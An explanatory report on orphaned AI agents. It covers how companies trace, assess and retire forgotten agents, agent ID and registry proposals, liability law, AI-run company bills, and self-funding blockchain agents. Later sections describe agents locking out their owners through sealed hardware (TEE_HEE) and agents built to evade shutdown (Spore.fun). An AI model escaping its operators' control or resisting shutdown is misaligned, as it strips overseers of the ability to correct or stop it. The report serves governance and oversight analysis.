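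The other figures come from surveys, so they depend on what the respondents knew. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, ran one and discloses that Token Security paid for it and helped write the questions. The alliance ran another with Aembit, which also sells identity software. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes that survey's sample, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports one of the results. The research firm EMA did a third for Cequence Security, another security company, and Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) summarises it. The news site VentureBeat ran its own survey, which Plumb's *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (2026) covers.

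| Source | Sponsor | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | Arrakis, agent-security seller | Thousands of customers' agents | Enabled agents with no run in 60 days | 76% |
| | | | Enabled agents with no run in 180 days | 44% |
| Token Security | Itself, identity seller | Not given | Chatbots with access to company systems that nobody has used since their creation | 65.4% |
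| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, identity seller | 418 IT and security professionals | Found a previously unknown agent in the past year | 82% |
| | | | Have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Aembit, identity seller | 228 IT and security professionals | Can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's | 68% |
| Mascellino | Cequence, security seller | 202 technology and security leaders | Lack a reliable inventory of agents | 47% |
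| | | | Agent pilots paused indefinitely or discontinued | 30% |
| Plumb | VentureBeat, publisher | 107 enterprises | Control agents' spending only with after-the-fact logs | 21% |

None of these figures measures the share of agents that nobody is responsible for. The head of Arrakis says that in most companies nobody owns an unused agent, but his company's percentages measure only runs, and an agent may sit dormant under an attentive sponsor or run every night without an owner. The 82% is also less alarming than it looks, because a company with a thousand agents would count if it had found just one it didn't know about.

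The number of orphaned agents also depends heavily on the definition. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) calls an agent orphaned if its owner has left or has a deactivated account. *Control 3.6*, part of a governance framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's products, also includes agents that have been inactive for too long, typically 90 days. At least 44% of the agents Arrakis examined might be orphaned under that broader definition, but the share under Microsoft's could be almost anything.

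Of the two Arrakis figures, the 180-day figure is the better guide to disuse because it excludes agents that run every three months, though it still includes annual jobs. More worryingly, outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents (about 19% of all enabled agents) through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts an agent without checking who sent the request.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) models the number of agents in a company rather than counting them. Agents leave behind scripts and automations, some of which are also agents, and the total grows exponentially if new agents appear faster than the company retires old ones. Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each produces an average of 0.1 new agents a month. If the company retires 5% of its agents a month, it will have about 180 after a year. If it retires 15%, it will have 54. Nobody has measured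 either rate in a real company.

### From the log entry to the sponsor

The following case is invented. On December 1, the security team at a furniture retailer notices that something reads about 4,000 customer records at 02:00 every night. It turns out to be an agent built by Tom, a customer service analyst who left the company six months ago.

The team starts with the database's access log, which lists the time, the records read, the network address and the API key used. The log proves that something holding the key read the records, but not that it was an AI agent. If the database kept no log, the team could turn logging on and wait a night, provided the reads didn't look like theft.

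The team next checks the company's credential store, which shows that Tom requested the key for an agent called Late Delivery Helper. He built the agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Its run history shows a run at 02:00 every night, so it is probably the one the team is looking for. If several programs with the same key ran at that hour, the team could give each one its own key and see which appeared in the next night's log.

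The log might instead have named an employee, because an agent on someone's computer often uses that person's access. Such agents made up 68.6% of the agents Token Security found at its customers. If the log named an employee, the team would have to examine that person's computer. Canale and Soulis built a detector that scans Windows computers for agents every hour, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. Hourly scans could miss a nightly five-minute job at 02:00 every time it runs.

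According to its configuration, the agent now finds overdue orders, saves a list of them in a shared folder and asks a second agent to draft apologies. Tom may have first built it to do something different, so the team checks the version history, which shows no changes since May. A team without a version history should at least save a copy of the configuration before anyone edits it.

Copilot Studio's inventory lists Tom as creator and owner, and personnel records confirm he left on June 1. The creator field identifies the account that made the agent, but not the person who asked for it. If the field were empty, the audit log might show who created the agent. Phoning Tom may be the quickest way to learn what the agent was for.

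Security staff could have found the agent in June. Microsoft publishes a query for its security software called *AI Agents – Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners*. It makes a list of the company's enabled accounts, takes the latest record of each agent and then applies two filters:

```
| where AgentStatus != "Deleted"
| where not(OwnerAccountUpns in (EnabledAccountUpns))
```

The first filter removes deleted agents, and the second keeps any agent whose owner isn't on the list of enabled accounts. Microsoft advises customers to give each of these agents a new owner or retire it.

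The query checks only accounts, so it would have missed Late Delivery Helper if the company had forgotten to disable Tom's account. Incomplete account data would make it flag agents whose owners are still at the company. The query also skips agents registered in Agent 365, Microsoft's newer management system. A companion query, *A365 AI Agents*, covers those. Microsoft has since replaced the table that the original query reads, so customers need to adapt the query.

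The company's Entra directory lists Tom's former manager, Priya, as the agent's current sponsor. Entra transferred the role to her automatically, and she has never heard of the agent. Her listing there shows that she has the authority to decide the agent's future, but not that she knows enough to do so. If the directory listed no sponsor, the head of the department that owns the customer data should appoint one by a fixed date. *Control 3.6* allows seven days to deal with an ownerless agent that serves the whole enterprise, and 30 days for a personal one. An enterprise agent is suspended automatically if nobody deals with it within the seven days.

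### From the trigger to the budget

The configuration schedules a run for 02:00, which explains the nightly runs. The run history also shows a few afternoon runs, which the warehouse's software started through a webhook when a delivery was late. The history records what started each run. Without that record, the team could compare the start times with the schedule and with events in other systems.

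To find the agent's credentials, the team checks its configuration and each service's list of authorised programs. The agent has a database key that never expires and a token for the shared folder. Disabling Tom's account in June did not affect the key, because the database accepts it from anyone who has it. According to Pogorelec, 19% of the agents Arrakis examined had permanent keys or tokens in their configurations. If a service has no list of authorised programs, the team should check what else depends on the keys Tom could have used, then replace all of them.

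The audit log shows that Late Delivery Helper's account created two programs in April. One is a script that deletes lists more than 30 days old. The team pauses it at once because the lists are evidence. The other is a small agent that emails the warehouse every Monday about overdue orders. Without the log, the team would have to look for programs that use the same credentials or became active shortly after one of Late Delivery Helper's runs.

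Another team started the agent that drafts apologies separately, so it is not a descendant. It still matters to the investigation because it can read payment histories. Late Delivery Helper can't read them itself but could request them from this agent, so a list of its own permissions understates what it can obtain. If the company's server records the chain of actors in a delegation token, that chain might show such a request.

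The last record is the bill. The agent costs $40 a month, which customer service pays through an annual plan that renewed automatically in October. The payment shows that money is available, but it doesn't show that anyone chose to spend it on this agent. If the bill doesn't list costs by agent, the team can estimate this agent's cost from its run history.

### Whether the agent is needed

Priya now knows where the agent came from, but she still has to decide whether to keep it. According to its description, it is meant to help staff phone customers whose furniture is late. She knows the company replaced those calls with automatic text messages in August. The agent is therefore no longer needed, unless someone has found another use for the lists.

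The shared folder's log goes back six months. No person has opened a list since August, but the drafting agent opens every one and writes apologies that nobody sends. A search of other systems' settings finds nothing else that reads the folder. This is decent evidence that nobody needs the lists, but not proof, since the log doesn't cover a full year and the search would miss a link inside someone's spreadsheet.

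Priya could suspend the agent for a trial period to find out whether anyone needs it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody does, that the suspension would then cost $200 a day, and that the person affected would complain within three days. The expected cost of the trial is 0.1 × $200 × 3, or $60. Leaving the agent on costs $40 a month plus the risk from its key. If the key has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking each month, and a leak would cost $2 million, that risk adds an expected $200 a month. These numbers are guesses, but the trial would be a mistake only if they were badly wrong.

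A trial suspension would be reckless for an agent whose absence could injure someone, such as one that checks a hospital's prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The hospital should first run a substitute alongside the agent and compare the results.

Late Delivery Helper runs every night and another agent reads its lists, but no person benefits, so it is used but not needed. An agent can also be needed even though it rarely runs. AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of disaster-recovery agents, which are idle most of the time but essential in an emergency. A company that deleted every agent with no runs in the past year might delete the one that restores its backups.

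A fall in use is also ambiguous. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that users may abandon an agent that passes every benchmark, and that monitoring shows the decline but not the reason for it. Staff may no longer have the problem the agent was meant to solve, or they may still have it and find the agent useless. In the second case, the company should retire the agent but still needs another way to solve the problem.

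### What keeps it running

An agent that nobody needs may still be running for several reasons at once, so the team should change one thing at a time and watch what happens.

| Possible cause | Test | Result for Late Delivery Helper |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule | Pause it and see whether the agent starts at the usual time | The 02:00 runs stop |
| An event trigger | Compare start times with events elsewhere, then block the trigger | The afternoon runs stop |
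| A parent that restarts it | End a run and see whether another program starts a new one | No new run |
| Live credentials | Look for use of the key when the agent isn't running | The Monday agent uses it |
| Renewed funding | Find the latest payment and whoever approved it | The plan renewed automatically |
| No one with authority to stop it | Ask who may switch it off, and whether they know the decision is theirs | Priya may, but didn't know |

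An agent can't do much without credentials and money, although they don't start it. Here the key is in use while Late Delivery Helper is off because the Monday agent is using it. If the team couldn't explain the key's use, a second copy of the agent or a thief might be using it, and the team should revoke the key immediately instead of continuing with the tests.

A spending limit can stop a forgotten agent, but 21% of the enterprises in Plumb's report find out only afterwards what their agents spent. An agent that costs $40 a month is also unlikely to reach a limit, so funding that expires unless someone renews it would work better here.

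An agent may still be running because nobody has the authority to stop it. This cause is the hardest to find because logs don't record it. The team has to ask people, since each department may think the decision belongs to another. In OpenAI's case, staff traced the June alert to a particular run and still let it continue.

### A safe order of retirement

If an agent isn't doing any harm, its retirement should begin with the steps that are easiest to undo:

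1. Stop new work. The team pauses the schedule, blocks the webhook and lets any current run finish.
2. Suspend the agent. The team disables the agent and its key but deletes neither. Anything else that needs the key gets its own first.
3. Watch for breakage. The suspension should last long enough to include any monthly or year-end work that might depend on the agent.
4. Settle the descendants. Each one gets its own sponsor or goes through the same process.
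5. Revoke the credentials. The team permanently withdraws the key and the folder token, and checks that both have stopped working.
6. Keep the records. These include the configuration, the run history, the list of descendants and the reasons for the decision.

Suppose the team suspends Late Delivery Helper on December 7. Nobody misses its lists until January, when finance complains that it can't find the year's last list, which it uses to estimate the compensation owed to customers. The folder's log didn't show that finance used the lists because it had last done so the previous January. The team could turn the agent back on for one night, but the warehouse's software can produce the same figure, so Priya decides to retire the agent.

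The warehouse, however, relies on the Monday agent's emails. The agent has been using its parent's key, so the team gives it its own before the suspension to keep the emails coming. The team also assigns it a sponsor in the warehouse. Revocation still has to be a separate step at the end. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* notes that tokens can remain valid long after someone has disabled the agent that used them.

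AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* sets out five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. A deprecated agent accepts no new integrations but can still serve existing users. Before decommissioning it, the company analyses what depends on it. Automated steps then remove its resources, revoke its permissions, update the registry and notify dependent systems.

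AWS's procedure is less cautious than the order above because it has no trial suspension. It relies on a registry of each agent's dependencies, and nobody would have thought to list finance's yearly visit to a shared folder. It also has no separate step for agents that the retired agent created, although it says that decommissioning should leave no orphaned resources. Its advice to automate the steps is good, since a person working through a checklist could easily forget the folder token.

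AWS calls for an auditable history of each agent but doesn't say how long to keep it. *Control 3.6* requires financial firms to keep their register of orphaned agents for six years after an agent is retired, in a form that nobody can alter. That would be excessive for a tool that books meeting rooms, but not for an agent that read customer records every night for a year.

If the agent is doing harm, the company should stop it first and can look for broken dependencies afterwards. AWS recommends an emergency switch that revokes an agent's permissions and halts it immediately. The team should still save the agent's records before stopping it if this takes only a moment.

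### Approving renewals without looking

Most of this work would have been unnecessary if someone had asked Priya every few months whether the agent should continue. The usual objection to such reviews is that sponsors approve everything. A manager who reviews 40 agents twice a year, at 15 minutes per review, spends 20 hours a year on them. Clicking "approve" 80 times without checking takes a few minutes, and nobody complains about an agent that keeps working.

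*Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), which reports a survey that Token Security paid for, gives this objection some support. In the survey, 68% of organisations review agents' permissions periodically, but only 19% are highly confident that agents are fully retired when no longer needed. Reviewers may be checking permissions without asking whether the agent should exist at all, so the survey doesn't show that they approve without looking.

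The best reply is to make agents expire by default and require evidence of use for renewal. If Priya ignores the renewal request, the agent stops. To keep it, she has to name a person who used its output in the past three months and say what for. By December, she couldn't have done this for Late Delivery Helper, because staff had stopped opening its lists in August. A count of runs or opened files shouldn't be enough, because the drafting agent would have supplied plenty of both.

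An agent kept for emergencies needs a different kind of evidence, such as a successful test in the past year. Otherwise the rule would remove the agents that AWS warns about. Some sponsors will still invent a user to save effort, so someone should check a sample of renewals by contacting the people they name.

Expiry will also sometimes stop a useful agent because its sponsor was too busy to renew it. A warning and a period of suspension before deletion make this fairly easy to fix. If an agent's failure would be dangerous, the company should require a decision from a second person before the agent stops.

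Renewal requests can't reach agents that nobody registered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) observes that an agent that was never formally onboarded is unlikely to be formally retired. Expiring credentials can cut off some of these agents. If the retailer's database had issued only 90-day keys and required a person to request each replacement, Tom's agent would have lost access by the end of August, even if it had never appeared in any directory.

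## Agent IDs and registries across organisations

The furniture retailer's security team could trace Tom's agent because it had the company's logs, directory and personnel records. Another business that encounters the agent has none of these. Several proposals would give agents an ID that a stranger could use to find someone responsible, much as a number plate is used to trace a car's keeper.

### What an ID contains

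The most detailed early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* by Chan and colleagues, divides an ID into an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. If an AI company runs a shopping agent for 10,000 users, all 10,000 identifiers have the same system part but different instance parts. The attributes are whatever someone dealing with the agent might need to know. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a system card (the developer's account of what the system can do and how it performed in tests), a record of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

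The ID is attached to an instance because a user account doesn't distinguish between one user's agents, and an API key usually works at only one service. Suppose an agent starts sending spam to a forum and malformed requests to a shop. Each site can block it, but the agent can move on to a third. If both sites report the same ID, the company that runs the agent can see that one instance is causing both problems and shut it down.

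Chan and colleagues expect that company, the deployer, to issue the ID. This makes sense because the deployer knows when a user starts a new session and usually has the user's contact details. But it may not notice when a user's own software combines two instances, and people who run agents on their own computers have no deployer. For these people, the paper suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites.

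Anyone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer created it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures address the first two. Confirming that the ID belongs to the agent is harder because a copied ID still has a genuine signature, so the issuer also has to link the ID to the agent's messages. Even a genuine ID can contain outdated attributes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

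Users have little reason to give their agents IDs, so others would have to pressure them to do it. Secure web connections spread this way, after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked them. Banks could ask for an ID before a large payment, and websites could slow down agents without one. But Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials and would still let agents without IDs use services. One of their examples supports this caution. In it, police use IDs to trace sub-agents that make scam calls, but Chan and colleagues concede that network addresses might have led to the same person, so the IDs may only have saved time.

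### A registry that hides names

At a two-day workshop in August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators worked out a more private design (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). An agent registers with a third party, names the legal person responsible for it, and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" that doesn't reveal the name. "Pairwise" normally means that each business sees a different identifier for the same agent, so businesses can't combine their records to work out whose it is. This gives up something Chan and colleagues wanted, because the forum and the shop would report different identifiers and only the registry could tell that they belonged to one agent.

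The registry also holds a profile of the agent, listing its models and provider, its principal, what it may do and who approved that, and possibly a short description of its aim. A business could ignore all this, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts, including the link to the principal, in escrow and release them only through legal process after the agent has caused harm.

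Suppose a landscaping company registers an agent that compares tree prices. A nursery that admits only registered agents to its wholesale price list checks the agent's identifier and lets it in. Over a spring weekend, the agent sends so many requests that the nursery's website fails, and the nursery loses $18,000 in orders. The nursery's log contains the identifier but no name, so the nursery takes the log to a court, which orders the escrow firm to reveal who registered the agent. The firm names the landscaping company, and the nursery sends the company a claim.

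| Party | What it sees before the court order | What it sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nursery | The identifier, and confirmation that it is valid | The landscaping company's name and address |
| Registry | The agent's profile, and the nursery's query | The fact that a court ordered disclosure |
| Escrow firm | Which company the identifier belongs to | The court's order |
| Court | The nursery's log and its estimate of the loss | The landscaping company's name |
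| Landscaping company | Its own agent's activity, if it looks | The nursery's claim |
| Other nurseries | Their own identifiers for the same agent | Nothing new |

The proposal doesn't settle when a registry should reveal a principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues write in one place that outsiders could trace an agent by asking the registry "as necessary", and in another that escrowed data would be released only through legal process. The difference matters to people with small claims. The nursery might go to court over $18,000, but few people would do so over a blog post like MJ Rathbun's. A registry could help them by forwarding their complaints to the principal without revealing the principal's name.

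The lookup also leads to the principal, who may not be able to stop the agent. If a software company runs the agent for the landscapers, the nursery needs to reach that company while the website is failing. The profile's entry for the provider should therefore be visible without a court order.

### Copies, mergers and 20-millisecond agents

Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that people copy or merge, and for agents that exist for only 20 milliseconds, but they don't explain how. Chan and colleagues give rules for copied and merged agents.

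Suppose the landscapers' agent makes a thousand copies of itself. If they all share one identifier, the nursery can't block one copy without blocking the rest. Chan and colleagues would give each copy its own ID with a link to the original. The nursery could then block a single copy, or the original and all its copies if the original's instructions were at fault. It should also apply its request limits to the whole group, because a limit of 60 requests a minute per identifier would let a thousand copies send 60,000. In a pseudonymous system, the nursery would therefore need to know which identifiers belong together, even if it doesn't know whose they are.

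A user can break the link between an agent and its past record by pasting the old instance's instructions and history into a new session. A deployer could look for similarities among a user's sessions, but would have to read them. The registry's link to the principal is harder to break, as long as the user registers the new agent honestly.

A merged agent gets a new ID linked to both parents, since the parents may keep running separately. This preserves both incident records but doesn't show who is responsible for the merged agent. If the landscapers' agent merges with a haulage firm's agent, each firm could blame the other's half. The registry could refuse to register the merged agent until one firm accepts responsibility or both accept it jointly.

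A sub-agent that lives for 20 milliseconds may end before a distant registry can answer its request. An agent that always has one such sub-agent running would create 50 a second, or 4.32 million a day. Registering only the parent would be more practical, with the parent signing a short-lived credential for each sub-agent, like the delegation credentials described earlier. The parent's operator would have to keep a log of these credentials, because the sub-agent will have ended well before the nursery complains. The nursery would have to block the parent to prevent further harm.

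*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which is harder to establish because it means deciding which AIs make up one lasting agent with consistent goals. A registry can provide thin identity alone. That is enough for the nursery, which wants compensation and doesn't need to decide whether a thousand copies are one agent or a thousand.

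### Stolen IDs and shell companies

If a thief steals the landscapers' key, the lookup leads to an innocent company. Chan and colleagues warn that people may lack the money or expertise to fight such accusations, and say an ID shouldn't be conclusive evidence. The landscapers' logs might show that their agent was idle that weekend, though a court might suspect them of editing the logs. If the agent used a different key with each business, a thief who stole one key could impersonate it at only one business. The registry would also need a quick way to warn businesses about stolen keys.

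A successful lookup doesn't help much if it leads to a shell company. The escrow firm correctly names a company with no staff and $100 in the bank, owned by another company abroad. Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide behind layers like these, as they already do without AI. A shell company meets the workshop design's requirement for a legal person. A stricter registry could require the name of the human who ultimately controls the company, and insurance before the agent does anything risky. The insurance would help the nursery more than the name, which would mostly help the police, since limited liability generally protects owners from their companies' debts.

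### Evasion, surveillance and forgotten agents

One objection is that malicious operators won't register their agents. Services can respond by refusing to let unregistered agents take risky actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material. This should work fairly well at a bank, because it already checks its human customers' identities and an agent would gain little by posing as a person. It would work badly on a website that lets anyone open an account, because the site would have to make people prove that they are human, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues want to keep small. Someone could also lend an ID to a banned operator or buy things on the operator's behalf, which Chan and colleagues compare to buying alcohol for a minor.

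The surveillance objection is more serious. An assistant that books someone's doctor, flights and dinners leaves a detailed record of that person's life, and a registry that businesses query before every booking would hold much of that record. Pseudonyms and escrow would hide it from businesses, but not from a hacker who gets into the database or a government whose courts approve every request. The registry would collect less if agents carried signed proof of registration that a business could check without querying it. Lawmakers could also require IDs only for agents that businesses and governments run, but scammers would then describe their agents as personal, so some high-risk actions would still need an ID from everyone.

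An ID also doesn't show whether anyone still needs the agent. As suggested earlier for agents inside a company, registration could expire every 90 days unless a named person at the landscaping company renews it. The registry shouldn't accept a renewal from the agent itself. Expiry would be especially useful for an agent with no living principal, because nobody would renew its registration. The agent could keep running after expiry, but the nursery and other businesses that check IDs would turn it away. The registry should keep the record linking the agent to its principal after expiry, since a victim may discover the harm months later.

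### Why a name doesn't settle liability

Even if the landscaping company admits the agent was its own, it can deny that it owes the nursery anything. *Governing AI Agents*, by Kolt, explains why, using the common law of agency as a guide. It is only a guide because, on the usual legal view, a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, though only "at present".

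Under the rules for human agents, a principal is liable for harm an agent does within its actual authority, or that the principal later approves. The landscapers authorised price checks, but they could say they never authorised thousands of requests a second. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent, if the harm was foreseeable. The nursery would probably do better with this argument, but it would have to show that a careful landscaper would have expected the agent to overload a website. Kolt questions whether foreseeability is the right test for software that behaves so unpredictably.

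If the agent created sub-agents that caused the crash, the landscapers could also argue in their defence that they had never agreed to any sub-agents. Human agents can normally appoint sub-agents only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal.

Applying these rules unchanged could reward carelessness, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the agent, and a company might owe less by supervising its agent less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The developer could have limited how fast the agent sent requests for every customer, and it probably has more money than the landscapers. The nursery would therefore want the developer's name as well as the principal's.

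### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose going further than a registry by creating a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to the company, which anyone could trace to the human owners. The company could also pay damages from its own assets, which would help when the owners are abroad, bankrupt or dead, or when they took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to avoid causing harm because damages would use up money and computing power that they need for their goals.

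Kolt's doubts about incentives apply to this plan too, partly because AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which a penalty doesn't fix. The certificate is also better suited to contracts than to accidents, because the nursery can insist on seeing one before it signs a contract, but an agent without one can still crash a website.

Argentina may be the first country to try something similar. In May 2026, President Javier Milei submitted a bill that would create a category of company for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These companies would have limited liability and tax breaks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026). Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reported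 that the Senate was debating the bill in June. It was still a bill in late September, and ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

Accounts of the bill differ on whether a human must be in charge. PYMNTS's headline suggests that no human is needed, while *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) says the draft still requires one. The May draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business and share its profits and losses. An automated company would therefore seem to need at least one owner, even if no human manages it, but that owner might be another company, since a "person" in company law usually can be.

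Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, plans to start with a trial of the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. They argue in Fortune that a legal entity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims a clear party to claim damages from. An AIC could own property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Spotlight Delaware expected lawmakers to introduce the bill in 2027, so nobody can form an AIC yet.

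The Delaware House of Representatives' June 2 draft of *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would make agents easier to trace in some ways. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. Before dealing with a business, the AIC would have to disclose the member's name and contact details, a registration number and the date its trial ends. If the landscapers' agent worked for an AIC, the nursery would know whom to contact without going to court. Each trial could last at most 24 months, and the member would have to swear that it can terminate the agent. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, which would make it harder for an AIC to argue that software has no intent.

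Critics worry that companies like these could weaken the ownership chain at the point where it should lead to a person. In Delaware's trial, the member must be an organisation, so the first owner a stranger could identify would be another company. The draft doesn't require the applicant to disclose its own owners, although the committee in charge can ask for more information, and the applicant's records would not be public. The disclosures would also go only to organisations that do business with the AIC, so a private customer, such as the one who couldn't order trees that weekend, would receive none.

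Limited liability could leave victims without full compensation even when they know whom to sue. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, describes the member's protection as conditional, and the draft requires both the member and the AIC to have adequate capital. But suppose an AIC has $50,000 and its agent crashes the websites of ten nurseries, each of which loses $18,000. If the member keeps its protection and did nothing wrong itself, the nurseries can recover at most $50,000 of the $180,000 they lost. The Innovation Attorney adds that a contract would bind an AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. A supplier could therefore have trouble enforcing a contract, since the AIC would hold the proof.

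Ordinary companies can also fail to pay, but courts can question their human managers and sometimes hold them personally liable. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make compliance with A-corp rules a condition of access to American markets and computing. Hadfield and colleagues are more cautious because existing law may be enough and people could use AI-run companies to escape liability.

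Delaware's trial would probably strengthen the chain for businesses that deal with an AIC, because officials would approve each AIC and check its capital. A permanent law without those checks could easily weaken the chain. A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, is meant to prevent this. It would allow automated companies, subject to rules on identifying their real owners, human responsibility and protection for third parties. Such rules could keep a person at the end of the chain, although a victim's compensation would still depend on what that person, the company or an insurer could pay.

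## Blockchain agents without a reachable owner

Finding the person behind an agent is of limited use if that person can't stop it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, call this an incapacitation gap. They distinguish it from an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible person. Their example from outside AI is Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. A court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running on the Ethereum blockchain. Some developers want AI agents to be as hard to stop.

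### How an agent can lock out its owner

Such an agent needs its own money, which it can keep in a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has the wallet's private key, a secret number, can spend the money without identifying themselves to a bank, so an agent with the key can pay its own bills.

The agent also needs computing power that it can buy without a person's name on the account. On networks such as Akash and io.net, anyone can rent out a computer or pay in cryptocurrency to use one. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, match the two sides and handle the payment. Nobody can change a smart contract once it is running unless its author built in a way to do so.

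Even then, the person who deployed the agent could keep access by copying the key. A trusted execution environment prevents this. It is a protected part of a computer's chips that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. The agent's software creates the key inside it, so no human ever sees the key. The hardware also issues a signed statement of which code it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped the agent for something else.

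Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how developers used sealed hardware to give an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of an X account. The sealed program logged in to the agent's email and X accounts, replaced both passwords with ones it had generated, removed any phone number and ended all open sessions. After that, the developers couldn't post as the agent or reset its password. They could still switch off the one machine it ran on, because sealed hardware only stops people from reading or changing a program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns against treating a wallet as proof of independence, since operators can still shut down the models or servers an agent relies on.

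### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to build agents that support themselves. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala, a network that rents out sealed computing, launched it on December 25, 2024. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and promotes it on X, and the money it raises from traders pays for its computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring with slightly different settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent has to destroy itself. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), the agent's money then goes back to its parent agent, but according to Hu and Rong's *Spore in the Wild* (2025), it goes to a shared treasury.

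Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, all but 946 of them replies to other accounts. They also traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and held two hour-long interviews with core developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. Of these 14 agents, only the original was still alive on May 18, 2025, with $114,072 in its wallet.

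The study therefore shows that an agent can cover its own costs for some months and create successors, but not that the successors can last. It also doesn't show that an agent can support itself through useful work, because the money came from people speculating on tokens in what one developer called a very hot market.

The agents also had a lot of human help. Traders known as snipers, many of them using bots, watched the wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up the supply the moment a token appeared. The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven launches at once. They later replaced it with a system that tried out tokens quietly and abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying. Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the survival of later generations. The developers' involvement is hard to reconcile with Phala's advertising, which says the agents "evolve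 without human intervention".

Hu and Rong's papers conflict on whether anyone could stop the agents. Their 2025 study reports that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* both state that even the original developers can't terminate an agent once it is deployed, and neither paper explains the change. The developers may have removed the switch, but the 2025 study is better evidence because it drew on interviews with the developers, and both later papers rely on it.

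It is fairly easy to tell who started these agents because their family tree is public and leads back to Tong's team. It is harder to judge whether anyone needs the surviving agent. Its income shows that traders wanted its token, but they might have wanted it just as much if the agent had done nothing useful.

### When the owner dies

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* starts from Spore.fun and argues that such an agent would keep running, possibly for decades, after its owner dies, loses the keys or loses interest. If it ran out of money, it would only freeze, and anyone could revive it by adding money to its wallet. The scenario is fictional, but the argument's premises can be checked.

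| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent can earn enough to pay for its own running | Observed at Spore.fun, with speculators' money |
| The blockchain doesn't notice the owner's death, and the keys don't expire | True of an ordinary wallet |
| Nobody can shut the agent down | Doubtful, given the reported kill switch and the agents' dependence on X |
| Without an owner to correct it, the agent drifts towards whatever earns money | Partly observed: Adam and Eve, which began with identical code, took opposite positions on human involvement within weeks, but their developers were still there |
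| It may turn to crime, with no operator for a court to pursue | Speculation |

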